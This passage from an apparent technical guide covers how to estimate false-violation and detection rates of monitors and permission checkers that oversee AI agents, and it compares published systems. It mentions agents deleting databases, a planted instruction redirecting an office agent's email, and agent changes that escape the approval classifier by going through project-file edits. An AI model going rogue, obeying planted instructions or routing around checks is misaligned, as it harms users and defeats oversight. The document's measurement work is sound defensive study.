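The shop can also divide the unflagged runs by risk. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks its policies. Its daily sample favours content that other models score as risky, and the calculation gives less weight to items that were more likely to be chosen. Even content with a very low risk score has some chance of selection, because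 otherwise the estimate would leave out violations that the risk models miss. The shop could similarly review one in ten unflagged refunds above $200 and one in fifty of the rest.

### Hiding the rule's verdict

Reviewers who know that a rule flagged a run may look harder for a fault, or may just agree with the rule. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested a similar effect in a preregistered experiment with 410 people, who labelled the themes in excerpts from community conversations. Participants who saw labels suggested by a language model were no faster than the others, but they felt more confident and often adopted the suggestions. Grading the model against their labels significantly raised its measured performance.

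Deciding whether the customer consented to a refund is less subjective than labelling themes, so the effect may be smaller for agent runs. The shop can easily avoid it by shuffling the flagged and unflagged runs together, removing the flags, and giving reviewers the list of requirements instead of the workflow model. The same precaution makes sense for automated reviewers, since *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) concludes that showing a language model an earlier score makes its own score less independent. Mohl and colleagues let their reviewers see the scanners' output during the final test, which may have made the scanners look more accurate than they were.

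Hiding the verdict from reviewers is harder if the rule blocks calls, because the trace contains the rejection and usually a change in the agent's approach afterwards. Reviewers can still assess the proposed call with the rejection message removed, but they may guess that the call was blocked. Running a new rule in logging mode first avoids this problem.

### Weighting the results back to the whole log

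Suppose the reviewers reach these verdicts.

| | Runs in the log | Runs reviewed | Legitimate | Breaches | Log runs per reviewed run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 1,200 | 200 | 150 | 50 | 6 |
| **Unflagged** | 8,800 | 300 | 297 | 3 | 29.3 |

Multiplying each verdict count by the last column gives estimates for the whole log: 900 false violations, 300 correct flags, 8,712 ordinary legitimate runs and 88 missed breaches. The log therefore contains about 9,612 legitimate runs and 388 breaches.

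| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 1,200 / 10,000 | 12% |
| False share of flags | 900 / 1,200 | 75% |
| False-violation rate | 900 / 9,612 | 9.4% |
| Share of breaches caught | 300 / 388 | 77% |

Confusing these figures can lead to bad decisions. If the shop reports 75% as the false-violation rate, managers will think the rule interrupts three in four legitimate refunds and may scrap it, when it actually interrupts about one in eleven. If the shop reports 9.4% as the false share of flags, the people who handle flags will expect nine in ten to be real breaches, when only one in four is. The flag rate of 12% is fairly close to the false-violation rate here, but only because breaches are rare. If breaches were more common, a rule that flagged only breaches could have the same flag rate.

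Published work mixes up these terms too. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* reports that 39.4 to 57.9% of the alarms from several agent safety monitors concerned safe runs, and calls this a high false-positive rate. That figure is a false share of flags, so it is little help in estimating how often a safe run triggers an alarm.

Another mistake is to leave out the weights. The reviewers saw 447 legitimate runs, of which the rule had flagged 150, so the unweighted false-violation rate would be 34%. They saw 53 breaches, of which the rule had flagged 50, so it would seem to catch 94% of breaches. Both figures are far too high because flagged runs make up 40% of the sample but only 12% of the log.

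The results from Mohl and colleagues show how large the correction can be. One scanner, based on GPT-5.4, looked for tasks with unclear instructions about the format of the answer. Reviewers confirmed this fault in 20 of the runs they read, and the scanner had flagged 14 of those 20, or 70%. After weighting, its estimated detection rate was 25%, because each of the six faults it missed represented many unreviewed runs. Weighting also reduced its estimated false-positive rate from 17% to 3%.

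### Confidence intervals

A different sample of 200 flagged runs would probably not contain exactly 150 legitimate ones. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true share:

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the share in the sample, $n$ is the number of runs reviewed, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With $\hat p = 0.75$ and $n = 200$, the interval is about 69 to 80%.

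The more familiar formula, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, gives almost the same answer for the flagged runs but fails for rare events. For 3 breaches in 300 unflagged runs, it gives a range from −0.1% to 2.1%, and for no breaches the range has zero width. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many small tests and found that the formula's nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals.

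The Wilson interval for 3 breaches in 300 sampled runs is about 0.3 to 2.9%, or between 30 and 255 missed breaches among the 8,800 unflagged runs. If the estimate of 300 correct flags is right, the rule catches between 54 and 91% of breaches, so the figure of 77% is very uncertain. One more breach in the sample would have lowered it to 72%.

The false-violation rate is much less sensitive to the number of missed breaches. Over the same range, it varies only from 9.3 to 9.5%, because a couple of hundred runs hardly matter in a denominator of more than 9,000. It depends mainly on the false share of flags. The interval for that share, 69 to 80%, gives a false-violation rate of about 8.6 to 10.0%. A shop that wants only the false-violation rate should devote most of its reviewing time to flagged runs. To estimate the share of breaches the rule catches, it needs to review far more unflagged runs.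 If it reviewed 1,200 unflagged runs and again found breaches in 1%, the range for the share caught would narrow from 54–91% to about 66–86%.

*TensorBound* (2026), a study of faults in the software that runs AI models, provides a real example of the same problem. Its filter kept 780 bug reports, and human reviewers confirmed that 264 of them described the type of fault under study. To estimate how many the filter had missed, reviewers also read 600 of the 6,729 rejected reports and found four. Scaling up gives about 45 missed faults, so the filter caught roughly 85% of the total. The Wilson interval for four in 600 is equivalent to 17 to 114 missed faults, which puts the share caught between 70 and 94%.

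The intervals don't include the uncertainty from cases that the reviewers couldn't settle. Suppose that 10 of the 50 flags counted above as correct were such cases. Counting them as legitimate would raise the share of flags that are false from 75% to 80% and the false-violation rate from 9.4% to 9.9%. The shop should report both versions.

### When the sample contains no breaches

Suppose the shop had reviewed only 50 unflagged runs and found no breaches. The rule could still miss many breaches. If the true share of breaches among unflagged runs is $p$, the chance of finding none in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. This chance falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. With $n = 50$, this gives an upper limit on $p$ of about 6%. Up to 528 of the 8,800 unflagged runs could therefore be breaches, and the rule might catch as few as 36% of all breaches.

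The calculation assumes that reviewers notice every breach they read. If they notice only a share $s$, the limit rises to about $3/(sn)$. Reviewers who noticed every fault would need about 60 runs with no faults found to show that fewer than 5% of runs had a fault. When planning their study, Mohl and colleagues calculated that they would need about 75 such runs if people noticed 80% of faults, and about 120 if a scanner detected half.

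### Repeated tasks and users

The Wilson interval and the rule of three both assume that runs are independent, but runs in agent logs often are not. Dorsch and colleagues' 690 database runs, for example, covered only 69 questions. If the refund agent handles the same customer's request ten times, and the rule wrongly flags every run for the same reason, the ten flags provide little more evidence than one would.

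A rough correction is to divide the sample size by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of runs per group and $\rho$ measures how similar the verdicts within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose the 200 flagged runs came from 40 customers with five runs each, and $\rho$ is 0.5. The divisor is 3, so the sample gives about as much information as 67 independent runs, and the interval for the share of flags that are false widens from 69–80% to 63–84%.

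The simplest remedy is to review one run per customer or task and weight it by the number of runs that customer or task had. The shop can also keep every run and use a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this for reviews of 82 scientific papers. It drew 82 papers at random with replacement, recalculated the estimate from all the reviews of those papers, repeated this 10,000 times, and took the middle 95% of the results.

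The number of groups, such as customers, matters more than the number of runs. Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual adjustment for grouped data gave unreliable intervals in small samples, and they recommend a Bayesian model that represents the groups explicitly. If the sample covers only three or four customers, no method will produce a precise estimate for customers outside the sample.

### Correcting for an imperfect judge

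A language model can review far more runs than people can, but it makes mistakes. Suppose the shop has a model judge all 1,200 flagged runs, and it calls 70% of them legitimate. To correct this figure, the shop needs to know two properties of the judge:

- **Sensitivity:** the share of truly legitimate flagged runs that the judge calls legitimate, here 0.9.
- **Specificity:** the share of true breaches that the judge calls breaches, here 0.8.

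If $\theta$ is the true legitimate share, the judge will call a share $p = 0.9\,\theta + 0.2\,(1-\theta)$ legitimate, because it also accepts 20% of the breaches. Solving for $\theta$ gives the Rogan-Gladen formula, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct for imperfect medical tests:

$$\theta = \frac{p+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1} = \frac{0.7+0.8-1}{0.9+0.8-1} = \frac{0.5}{0.7} \approx 71\%$$

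The two kinds of error nearly cancel here, but if the judge had labelled 40% of the flags legitimate, the corrected share would have been 29%.

The judge's sensitivity and specificity are uncertain too, because they are estimated from a sample of runs that both people and the judge have reviewed. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. If the shop's figures came from 100 legitimate runs and 100 breaches, this method's interval for the corrected share would be about 64 to 80%. The interval for the judge's raw figure of 70% would be 67 to 73%, which is misleadingly narrow.

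The corrected interval is also wider than the 69 to 80% that people obtained by reviewing 200 flagged runs directly, so the judge saved no human work in this example. The judge would be more useful if it were more accurate, or if the shop could reuse the same 200 human labels next month.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows why reusing the labels is risky. The denominator of the formula, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Dividing by a small J magnifies any error in the numerator, and J can change when the judge assesses a different model's work. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3. Sharing one set of human labels between the two models led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which was more accurate. If the shop updates its agent's model, it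 should check the judge again on new runs before comparing this month's rate with last month's. It should also measure the judge's accuracy separately on flagged and unflagged runs, since flagged runs are probably harder to judge.

Fiedler found that another method, PPI++, was more stable with weak judges. It starts from the human estimate and uses the judge only to adjust it:

$$\hat\theta = \bar Y + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{all}} - \hat p_{\text{reviewed}})$$

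PPI++ estimates the legitimate share as $\bar Y + \lambda(\hat p_{\text{all}} - \hat p_{\text{reviewed}})$, where $\bar Y$ is the share that people found in a random sample, $\hat p_{\text{reviewed}}$ is the share that the judge found in the same sample, and $\hat p_{\text{all}}$ is the share that the judge found in the larger set. It chooses $\lambda$ to minimise the variance of the estimate. Suppose people call 75% of 200 flagged runs legitimate, while the judge calls 72.5% of those runs and 70% of the larger set legitimate. With $\lambda = 0.6$, the estimate is $75 + 0.6\times(70-72.5) = 73.5\%$. If the judge's verdicts are unrelated to the human ones, $\lambda$ is near zero and the estimate stays close to the human figure. However, PPI++ generally needs new human labels for each model.

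No correction helps if the automated check never reports a problem, because its sensitivity is then 0 and its specificity 1, and the Rogan-Gladen formula gives 0/0. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automated quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. In a later set of 220 conversations, the judge that scored them noted a suspected bug in 125, but the developers had not connected its scores to the gate, which rejected a conversation only if the agent crashed or failed a fixed test.

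### Using a judge to find missed breaches

An automated judge's reports of breaches are especially unreliable for unflagged runs, because breaches are rare among them. Dobi and colleagues show that if 0.1% of content breaks a policy and the judge wrongly reports 0.1% of acceptable content, about half of its reports will be false. When breaches are rare, false reports therefore distort the estimate much more than missed breaches do.

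Suppose a judge reports 90% of the breaches among the shop's unflagged runs but also 2% of the legitimate ones. It will report about 79 of the 88 missed breaches and 174 legitimate runs. If the shop counts all 253 as breaches, its estimate of the share of breaches caught will fall from 77% to 54%. The Rogan-Gladen formula can correct this, but only if the shop knows the judge's error rates very precisely. If the shop uses 2% for legitimate runs when the true rate is 2.5%, the corrected number of missed breaches will be about 138 instead of 88.

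It would be better for people to read all 253 reported runs than 300 random ones, because this takes less time and would uncover about 79 breaches instead of three. They should also read a random sample of the runs that the judge cleared. Even if 300 of those contained no breaches, by the rule of three there could still be up to about 85 among the roughly 8,500 cleared runs.

### How base rates change the share of true alerts

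The share of flags that are false rises as breaches become rarer, so a figure from a test set may not apply to a deployed agent. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors on runs by coding agents. In a "rogue" run, the agent departs from its authorised task in a way that causes or risks harm, for example by deleting a database. The best detector, a language model that checked each step, flagged 95.4% of 108 rogue runs and 5.6% of 108 clean ones.

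If a share $b$ of runs is rogue, the share of alerts that are true is

$$\frac{0.954\,b}{0.954\,b+0.056\,(1-b)}$$

| Share of runs that are rogue | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|
| 50%, as in the 216 test runs | 94% |
| 8.1%, as in StepShield's larger collection | 60% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 1.7% |

Felicia and colleagues report the 60% figure and describe 8.1% as a realistic rate of rogue runs. But they chose that rate when they built the collection, and a company whose agents rarely go rogue should expect a figure closer to the one in the last row. If only 0.1% of runs are rogue, the detector's false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.06% for 60% of alerts to be true. By the rule of three, establishing a rate that low would take almost 5,000 clean runs with no false alerts.

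Even the estimate that 60% of alerts are true is uncertain, because it depends on a false-positive rate calculated from six flags on 108 clean runs. The Wilson interval for that rate is about 2.6 to 11.6%, so the share of true alerts could be anywhere from 42 to 77%.

Felicia and colleagues also found many false flags in runs that contained a real violation. One detector used 847 text patterns and flagged 86% of rogue runs, but more than three-quarters of those alerts came before the agent had done anything wrong.

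### Converting a rate per action into a rate per run

Some systems report how often a rule wrongly flags an action, while operators usually want to know how often a run will be interrupted. If each of $k$ actions has the same chance $q$ of a false violation and the actions are independent, the chance of at least one is

$$1-(1-q)^k$$

Anthropic reports a false-positive rate of 0.4% per action for Claude Code's automatic approval system. At that rate, the chance of at least one false violation is about 8% in a run of 20 actions and 55% in a run of 200.

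The actions in a run are unlikely to be independent. They share a task, a user and often a tool, so a rule that wrongly flags one command will probably flag similar commands later in the run. In Claude Code, a blocked agent receives the reason and can try again, so one false violation may lead to another, or the agent may switch to an approach the rule accepts. The system stops the agent after three blocks in a row or 20 in total, which limits the number of blocks in a run.

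If false violations aren't independent, the average is still 0.8 per run of 200 actions, but the share of runs with at least one could be well above or below the estimated 55%. If one run in ten had eight and the rest had none, the share would be only 10%. It can't exceed 80%, because the probability of at least one event is never greater than the sum of the separate probabilities.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, included at least one block. If actions were independent and the false-positive rate were 0.4%, false violations alone would produce that figure in sessions of about 26 actions. But the 10% also includes correct blocks, and Anthropic does not say how long the sessions were. Anthropic interprets the figure as evidence that the system does useful work without slowing legitimate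 tasks, but the count alone can't show that.

Measuring the rate per run directly, by counting the legitimate runs that contain at least one flag, is safer. *E-valuator* (2025) uses the same idea to set an alarm threshold for agents. It records the highest score that each run in a calibration set reaches at any step, then sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of acceptable runs should exceed it. This controls false alarms over the whole run, regardless of its length or how strongly its steps depend on one another, as long as future runs resemble those in the calibration set.

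## False-violation rates reported for agent rule systems

Published false-violation rates for AI agents range from zero to 59%, partly because the systems differ but also in large part because the tests do. Progent, a system that restricts agents to a list of permitted calls, wrongly flagged about 6% of legitimate runs in one study and 59% in another. The rates given in earlier sections are 29.3% for generic approval rules on AgentDojo, 10% for AgentGuardian and 5.6% for StepShield's best detector.

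### Allowlists and conditions

*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison between types of rule. The VIGIL system checks agents that use skills, which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools for a particular kind of work. A skill's documentation often includes rules, such as validating an archive before deleting the original files. VIGIL turns these rules into formal conditions, much like the refund agent's precedence constraints. It can also require two steps to concern the same item, so validating one file doesn't permit the agent to use another.

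On 152 recorded runs, VIGIL flagged 8 of 80 benign runs (10%) and 69 of 72 runs with a violation (96%). Li and colleagues then rewrote the same rules for Progent as an allowlist, which permits only the calls it names. Progent flagged 47 of the 80 benign runs (59%) and 40 of the 72 runs with a violation (56%). Because these rates are nearly equal, a flag from Progent gave almost no information about whether a run was legitimate.

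All 47 false positives were harmless calls missing from the allowlist. The rules in a skill's documentation cover what the agent must do first or must never do, but rarely name every safe command, file path and argument. Progent missed violations because it examines one call at a time, so it can't detect whether an earlier validation took place.

VIGIL and Progent were tested on the same runs, with the same labels and written rules, so the comparison is fairly good. However, VIGIL's developers wrote Progent's allowlist, and a more permissive one would have flagged fewer benign runs. The gap was also much smaller on AgentDojo, where violations can usually be detected from a single call. There VIGIL flagged 35 of 329 benign runs (11%) and Progent flagged 49 (15%).

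Adding an entry to an allowlist can prevent false violations but also let attacks through. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) describes an office agent whose user sometimes asks it to email a colleague called Lily. In other runs, a planted instruction tells the agent to email her when the user asked only to delete a calendar event. If Lily's address is on the list, the attack succeeds, and if it isn't, the legitimate emails fail. A rule can separate the two cases only if it accounts for what the user asked for.

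Li and colleagues also tested a language model that read each run in full and judged it. The model flagged only 5 of the 80 benign runs, but it caught just 48 of the 72 violations. The difference between 8 and 47 false positives is unlikely to be chance, but the difference between 5 and 8 could easily be, since the 95% Wilson intervals are about 3 to 14% and 5 to 19%.

VIGIL's 10% false-violation rate may understate the rate in deployment. To choose benign runs, its developers sampled runs at random and kept those that followed the relevant rule, never triggered it, or had no rule that a trace could test. They discarded runs where the rule was ambiguous or the trace lacked the necessary evidence. A deployed checker has to judge those runs too, and probably makes many of its mistakes on them.

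In a separate test on 216 runs with published skills from companies such as NVIDIA and Databricks, VIGIL raised 44 alerts, of which the researchers confirmed 34. If the other ten were all false and each alert came from a different run, 23% of alerts were false. The false-violation rate was then 10 out of the 182 runs without a confirmed breach, or 5.5%, and would be higher if any of the 172 unflagged runs contained a breach.

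### When a language model writes the formal rule

VIGIL uses Claude Opus 4.6 to translate written rules into formal ones, and its false positives come from mistakes in that translation. One skill had a rule about bulk changes to a calendar. The model left out "bulk", so the formal rule covered every change, and VIGIL flagged an agent that had moved a single event. The refund agent would have the same problem if the model left out "above $200" when translating "refunds above $200 need a supervisor's approval".

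The model can also get the order of steps wrong. For example, it might turn "notify the customer after a refund" into a rule that the notification must come first, which would flag every correct run.

VIGIL checks each draft rule before using it and rejects any that refers to actions or arguments absent from the run. This catches an invented tool name but not a missing qualifier, because a rule without its qualifier still uses only real names. The program that applies the rules then follows the wrong rule exactly as written every time. To find the error, a person would have to compare the formal rule with the original sentence, or test it on a run that only just complies, such as one with a single calendar change.

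Li and colleagues ran two further tests of how much the translation depends on detail. When they removed each call's arguments, false positives rose from 10% to 16% of benign runs and detection fell from 96% to 64%. Without arguments, a rule about deleting certain files can only be translated into a rule about deleting in general. When they instead removed an intermediate step that tracks order and which objects a rule concerns, false positives rose to 12.5% and detection fell to 90%.

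*Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) compares several models that apply written rules directly. With only definitions of the rules, OpenAI Decisions had a false-positive rate of 3.0% and caught 87.7% of violations. Adding examples lowered the false-positive rate to 1.1% and raised the share of violations caught to 98.1%. The model itself did not change, so a published rate depends on how the rules are written as well as on the system that applies them.

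### Rules learned from recorded runs

Agent-Sentry learns from past runs instead of using written rules. It records where each argument came from, such as the user's request or an email from a stranger, and learns which patterns occur in legitimate runs and which in attacks. If the pattern is unclear, it checks whether sensitive values, such as account numbers, are familiar or come from a trusted source. A language model decides the remaining cases by comparing the action with the user's request.

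Sequeira and colleagues tested seven agents on a large benchmark of their own, with 3,299 benign runs and 2,081 successful attacks. They trained the system on four-fifths of the runs at a time and tested it on the rest. It blocked 3.6% of benign runs and 96.8% of attacks. (These rates are averages over the seven agents.)

The system trained on that benchmark blocked 35.6% of 126 benign runs of the original tasks from AgentDojo and a related benchmark, AgentDyn. The main reason is that important details in the original tasks often come from a file. If the user says "read payments.txt and pay the bill", the account number comes from the file, as an attacker's account number would. In the training data, users had usually given at least one of these details themselves. The original tasks also involved sequences of tools that the system hadn't seen before.

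The system allowed 83% of the travel agent's benign runs but only 45% of the shopping agent's. A version that used hand-designed patterns instead of a trained classifier blocked more benign runs on the large benchmark (10.7%) but fewer on the unfamiliar tasks (20.9%).

The paper's abstract gives a much better figure for the original tasks, with 95.1% of benign runs allowed and 4.9% blocked. That figure comes from the hand-designed version after the researchers had fitted its rules to every run in the test set. On the large benchmark, the same procedure reduced the share of benign runs blocked to 0.2%. Sequeira and colleagues argue that this procedure makes the comparison with Progent fair, because Progent's rules also draw on knowledge of the whole benchmark. That may be so, but the 4.9% can't be used to predict the rate for new requests. The hand-designed version blocked 12.9% of runs held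 back from fitting.

Progent showed the opposite pattern, blocking 30.8% of benign runs on the large benchmark and 6.3% on the original tasks. Agent-Sentry therefore looks far less disruptive than Progent on the large benchmark alone, but the test on unfamiliar tasks alone suggests the reverse.

### Zero false violations in small or simulated tests

Fokou (2026), in *PARALLAX*, tested a system called Parallax on 280 attacks and 50 legitimate actions, which included installing software packages, reading files and sending emails. In its default setting, Parallax blocked none of the legitimate actions and 277 of the attacks. In its strictest setting, it blocked all the attacks but also 18 of the legitimate actions (36%). Fokou sent the actions directly to the checker, without using an agent, to simulate an agent that an attacker fully controls.

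Parallax combines fixed rules, a pattern matcher, a trained classifier and a separate language model. The default setting skips the classifier for seven types of action, including writing files and sending emails. The classifier was trained to recognise planted instructions in text, and it often flagged ordinary file contents and emails as attacks. It caused 14 of the 18 false violations in the strictest setting.

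The language model caused the other four false violations. It receives only the proposed action, which protects it from manipulation but prevents it from checking whether the user asked for that action. The commands it blocked go through the same checks in the default setting, and Fokou attributes the different results to random variation in the model. Another run of the default test could therefore produce four false violations, or 8%.

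Fifty cases are too few to establish a rate near zero. By the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as 6%. Fokou also added rules after finding gaps during testing, and the published results are for the refined version. The refined rules would probably do somewhat worse on new cases.

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,000 simulated trials with a robot arm on a mobile base. The system blocked none of the 493 authorised actions and 490 of the 507 unauthorised ones. Each action was labelled with the permissions it needed, its risk level and the environments where it was allowed, so the checker mostly compared one list with another.

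The researchers attribute the false-rejection rate of zero to the simulation's "well-separated policy boundary" and expect false rejections in real deployments. The comparison systems' results support this explanation, since all five also had a rate of zero, including one that performed no checks.

### Anthropic's test on real traffic

In March 2026, Anthropic published test results for the classifier that approves or blocks actions in Claude Code's auto mode. The test used 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees. It is by far the largest test here and the only one that measured false positives on ordinary work. Auto mode has since become the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

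The classifier has two stages. A quick filter, instructed to block if in doubt, wrongly flagged 8.5% of benign actions. A slower check then reconsiders only the flagged actions, reasoning about each before deciding. This reduced the false-positive rate to 0.4%, but the share of real overeager actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. The slower check removed about 810 of 850 false flags and let through about five more of the 52 overeager actions.

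The 17% rate is based on only 52 actions, so its Wilson interval is wide, at about 9 to 30%. For the 0.4% rate, sample size matters less than how accurately the calls were labelled, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it established that they were benign. If it assumed that all 10,000 were, some of the roughly 40 blocked calls may have been blocked correctly, which would make the real false-positive rate lower. If reviewers checked the calls, the rate depends on how generously they interpreted the users' requests.

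It is also unclear whether the 10,000 calls include file reads and edits within the project, which Claude Code allows without running the classifier. If they do, the false-positive rate among the actions the classifier assessed would be higher than 0.4%.

Anthropic also tested the classifier with different inputs. A version given only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested. The published version also receives the user's messages. Parallax's language model does not receive them, which may partly explain its four false violations.

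### Ambiguous requests

Auto mode did much worse in tests with deliberately vague instructions. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced AmPermBench, a set of 128 tasks in which an agent cancels jobs, restarts services or deletes old files and code branches. An answer key for each task lists what the agent may change. In the paper's test of auto mode, 93 of 253 actions that changed something (36.8%) never reached the classifier, because the agent made the change by editing a project file. The classifier therefore couldn't wrongly flag any of these 93 actions, or block the ones that broke a rule.

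Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, used the same tasks in November to test the permission checkers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code. Claude Code blocked 19 of 52 authorised actions (37%) and 11 of 24 unauthorised ones (46%), Codex blocked 12 of 116 (10%) and 6 of 84 (7%), and Qwen Code blocked 15 of 49 (31%) and 7 of 35 (20%). Codex and Qwen Code therefore blocked a smaller share of unauthorised actions than of authorised ones, but the difference between the two rates was not statistically significant for any of the three checkers.

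The checkers often lacked the information they needed. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key allows the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention this limit. Of the 143 unauthorised actions, 132 broke only rules that appeared in neither the request nor earlier tool results.

Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request stating what the agent could change, and had the checkers judge the same recorded actions again.

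| Product | Authorised actions blocked: original request | With scope stated | Unauthorised actions allowed: original request | With scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 42% | 2% | 67% | 8% |
| Codex | 10% | 3% | 92% | 20–26% |
| Qwen Code | 29% | 2% | 80% | 20% |

Missed breaches and false violations both fell, whereas a stricter checker usually catches more breaches but also produces more false violations. For Codex, the fall in false violations could be due to chance (p = 0.057). The added sentences came from the answer key, so they were always complete and correct, which users' own instructions often won't be.

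The original-request figures in the table differ slightly from those above because the checkers' decisions varied between rounds. In three rounds, Claude Code's checker allowed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 unauthorised actions. Rates based on so few actions and a single round are therefore rough.

When Yang and colleagues replaced Claude Code's checker, Claude Sonnet 5, with the stronger Claude Opus 5.5, the number of unauthorised actions allowed fell from 10 to 1, but false violations on a separate set of 224 authorised actions from AgentDojo tasks rose from 23 to 134. Opus 5.5 had refused all 197 requests to make the slower, more careful decision, and Claude Code blocks an action if its checker gives no verdict. A system can therefore have a high false-violation rate because of how it handles missing verdicts, even if its rules are sound.

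### The rates side by side

The table gives each system's main results. "Caught" is the share of breaches or attacks that the system flagged or blocked.

| System and source | Type of rule | Unit | How the benign set was made | Benign cases | False-violation rate | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIGIL, Li and colleagues | Conditions translated from text | Run | Random benchmark runs, hand-checked, unclear ones dropped | 80 | 10% | 96% |
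| Progent, Li and colleagues | Allowlist | Run | Same runs | 80 | 59% | 56% |
| Agent-Sentry, Sequeira and colleagues | Learned patterns | Run | Generated tasks with no attack | 3,299 | 3.6% | 96.8% |
| Progent, Sequeira and colleagues | Allowlist | Run | Same runs | 3,299 | 30.8% | 97.7% |
| Agent-Sentry on unfamiliar tasks | Learned patterns | Run | Existing benchmark tasks with no attack | 126 | 35.6% | 90.9% |
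| Progent on those tasks | Allowlist | Run | Same runs | 126 | 6.3% | 88.4% |
| Parallax default, Fokou | Fixed rules, classifier and language model | Action | Developer's examples | 50 | 0% | 98.9% |
| Parallax strictest | Same, with the classifier on every action | Action | Same examples | 50 | 36% | 100% |
| Robot simulation, Qin and colleagues | Declared permissions | Action | Simulator's settings | 493 | 0% | 96.6% |
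| Auto mode, quick filter only, Anthropic | Language model with written rules | Action | Employees' real calls, labelling not explained | 10,000 in test | 8.5% | 93.4% |
| Auto mode, both stages | Same | Action | Same calls | 10,000 in test | 0.4% | 83% |
| Claude Code, Yang and colleagues | Language model with written rules | Action | Answer key for vague requests | 52 | 37% | 46% |
| Codex, Yang and colleagues | Language model with written rules | Action | Same tasks, its own agent's actions | 116 | 10% | 7% |
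| Qwen Code, Yang and colleagues | Language model with written rules | Action | Same tasks, its own agent's actions | 49 | 31% | 20% |

### Which comparisons are fair

Two rates are comparable if they come from the same cases with the same labels. VIGIL and Progent meet this condition on the 80 benign runs, as do the two settings of Parallax and the two stages of Anthropic's classifier. Agent-Sentry and Progent also meet it on the large benchmark, although only Agent-Sentry had learned from similar runs. The before-and-after figures from Yang and colleagues are particularly useful because only the request changed.

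Anthropic's 0.4% is a rate per action and VIGIL's 10% is a rate per run, so the two figures are not directly comparable. In long runs, 0.4% per action can add up to 10% or more per run, so the two systems might interrupt about the same share of runs.

Anthropic's 0.4% and the 37% for Claude Code on AmPermBench don't contradict each other. Both count actions and concern the same product, but the tests used different versions of the classifier's model, and the tasks differed even more. Employees' everyday calls probably include many that nobody would question, whereas AmPermBench consists of requests that don't specify what the agent may touch. A company whose staff give agents loose instructions about shared systems should expect a higher false-violation rate than Anthropic found, though probably below 37%, since some of its requests will be clear.

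The three products that Yang and colleagues tested can't be ranked by their false-violation rates. Each checker judged the actions of its own agent, and the agents proposed different actions. The products also differ in which actions they send for approval. Qwen Code checks every shell command, while Codex checks only commands that would change something. Codex has the lowest false-violation rate of the three mainly because it blocked very few actions of any kind.

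Differences in labelling are the hardest to correct for. Sequeira and colleagues counted a run as benign if nobody had planted an attack in it, which has the same weakness as AgentDojo's benign label. Li and colleagues compared each run with the skill's documentation, which is closer to checking a requirement, but they dropped the unclear cases. Yang and colleagues used an answer key that contained rules the user had never stated. None of these teams seems to have asked the owner of a rule whether a flagged action was acceptable. In a real workflow, the owner's answer could change whether many flags count as false violations, so an organisation can't take its own false-violation rate from this table.

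## What operators do when rules interrupt too much work

The people who respond to a rule's flags can often also weaken the rule. Suppose the refund agent pauses whenever a run departs from the fixed six-step sequence, and a supervisor has to approve the next step. If nearly every departure proves harmless, the supervisor may stop reading the requests, then approve a class of them in advance, and finally switch the check off. Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" for the stage when people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

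The story is plausible, but it makes several separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Step | At the shop | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Habitual approval | The supervisor approves requests without reading them | People miss more breaches when more of the requests are harmless, with the number of requests held constant |
| Broad standing permission | The supervisor permanently allows every refund the agent proposes | People grant more such permissions after false violations than after the same number of correct flags |
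| Checks switched off | The agent runs with no rule in force | The same people later turn checks off, and do so more often under stricter rules |
| More breaches | Unconfirmed refunds go out | Breaches per run rise after the change, compared with similar teams that made no change |

Nobody seems to have published evidence of this kind for the whole sequence. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a catalogue of design decisions for the software around agents, includes the claim that harmless approval requests push people towards a permissive mode. It grades this claim as "seen once" and believed, but grades several related claims about approval requests as tested.

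### Approvals and permissions in Claude Code

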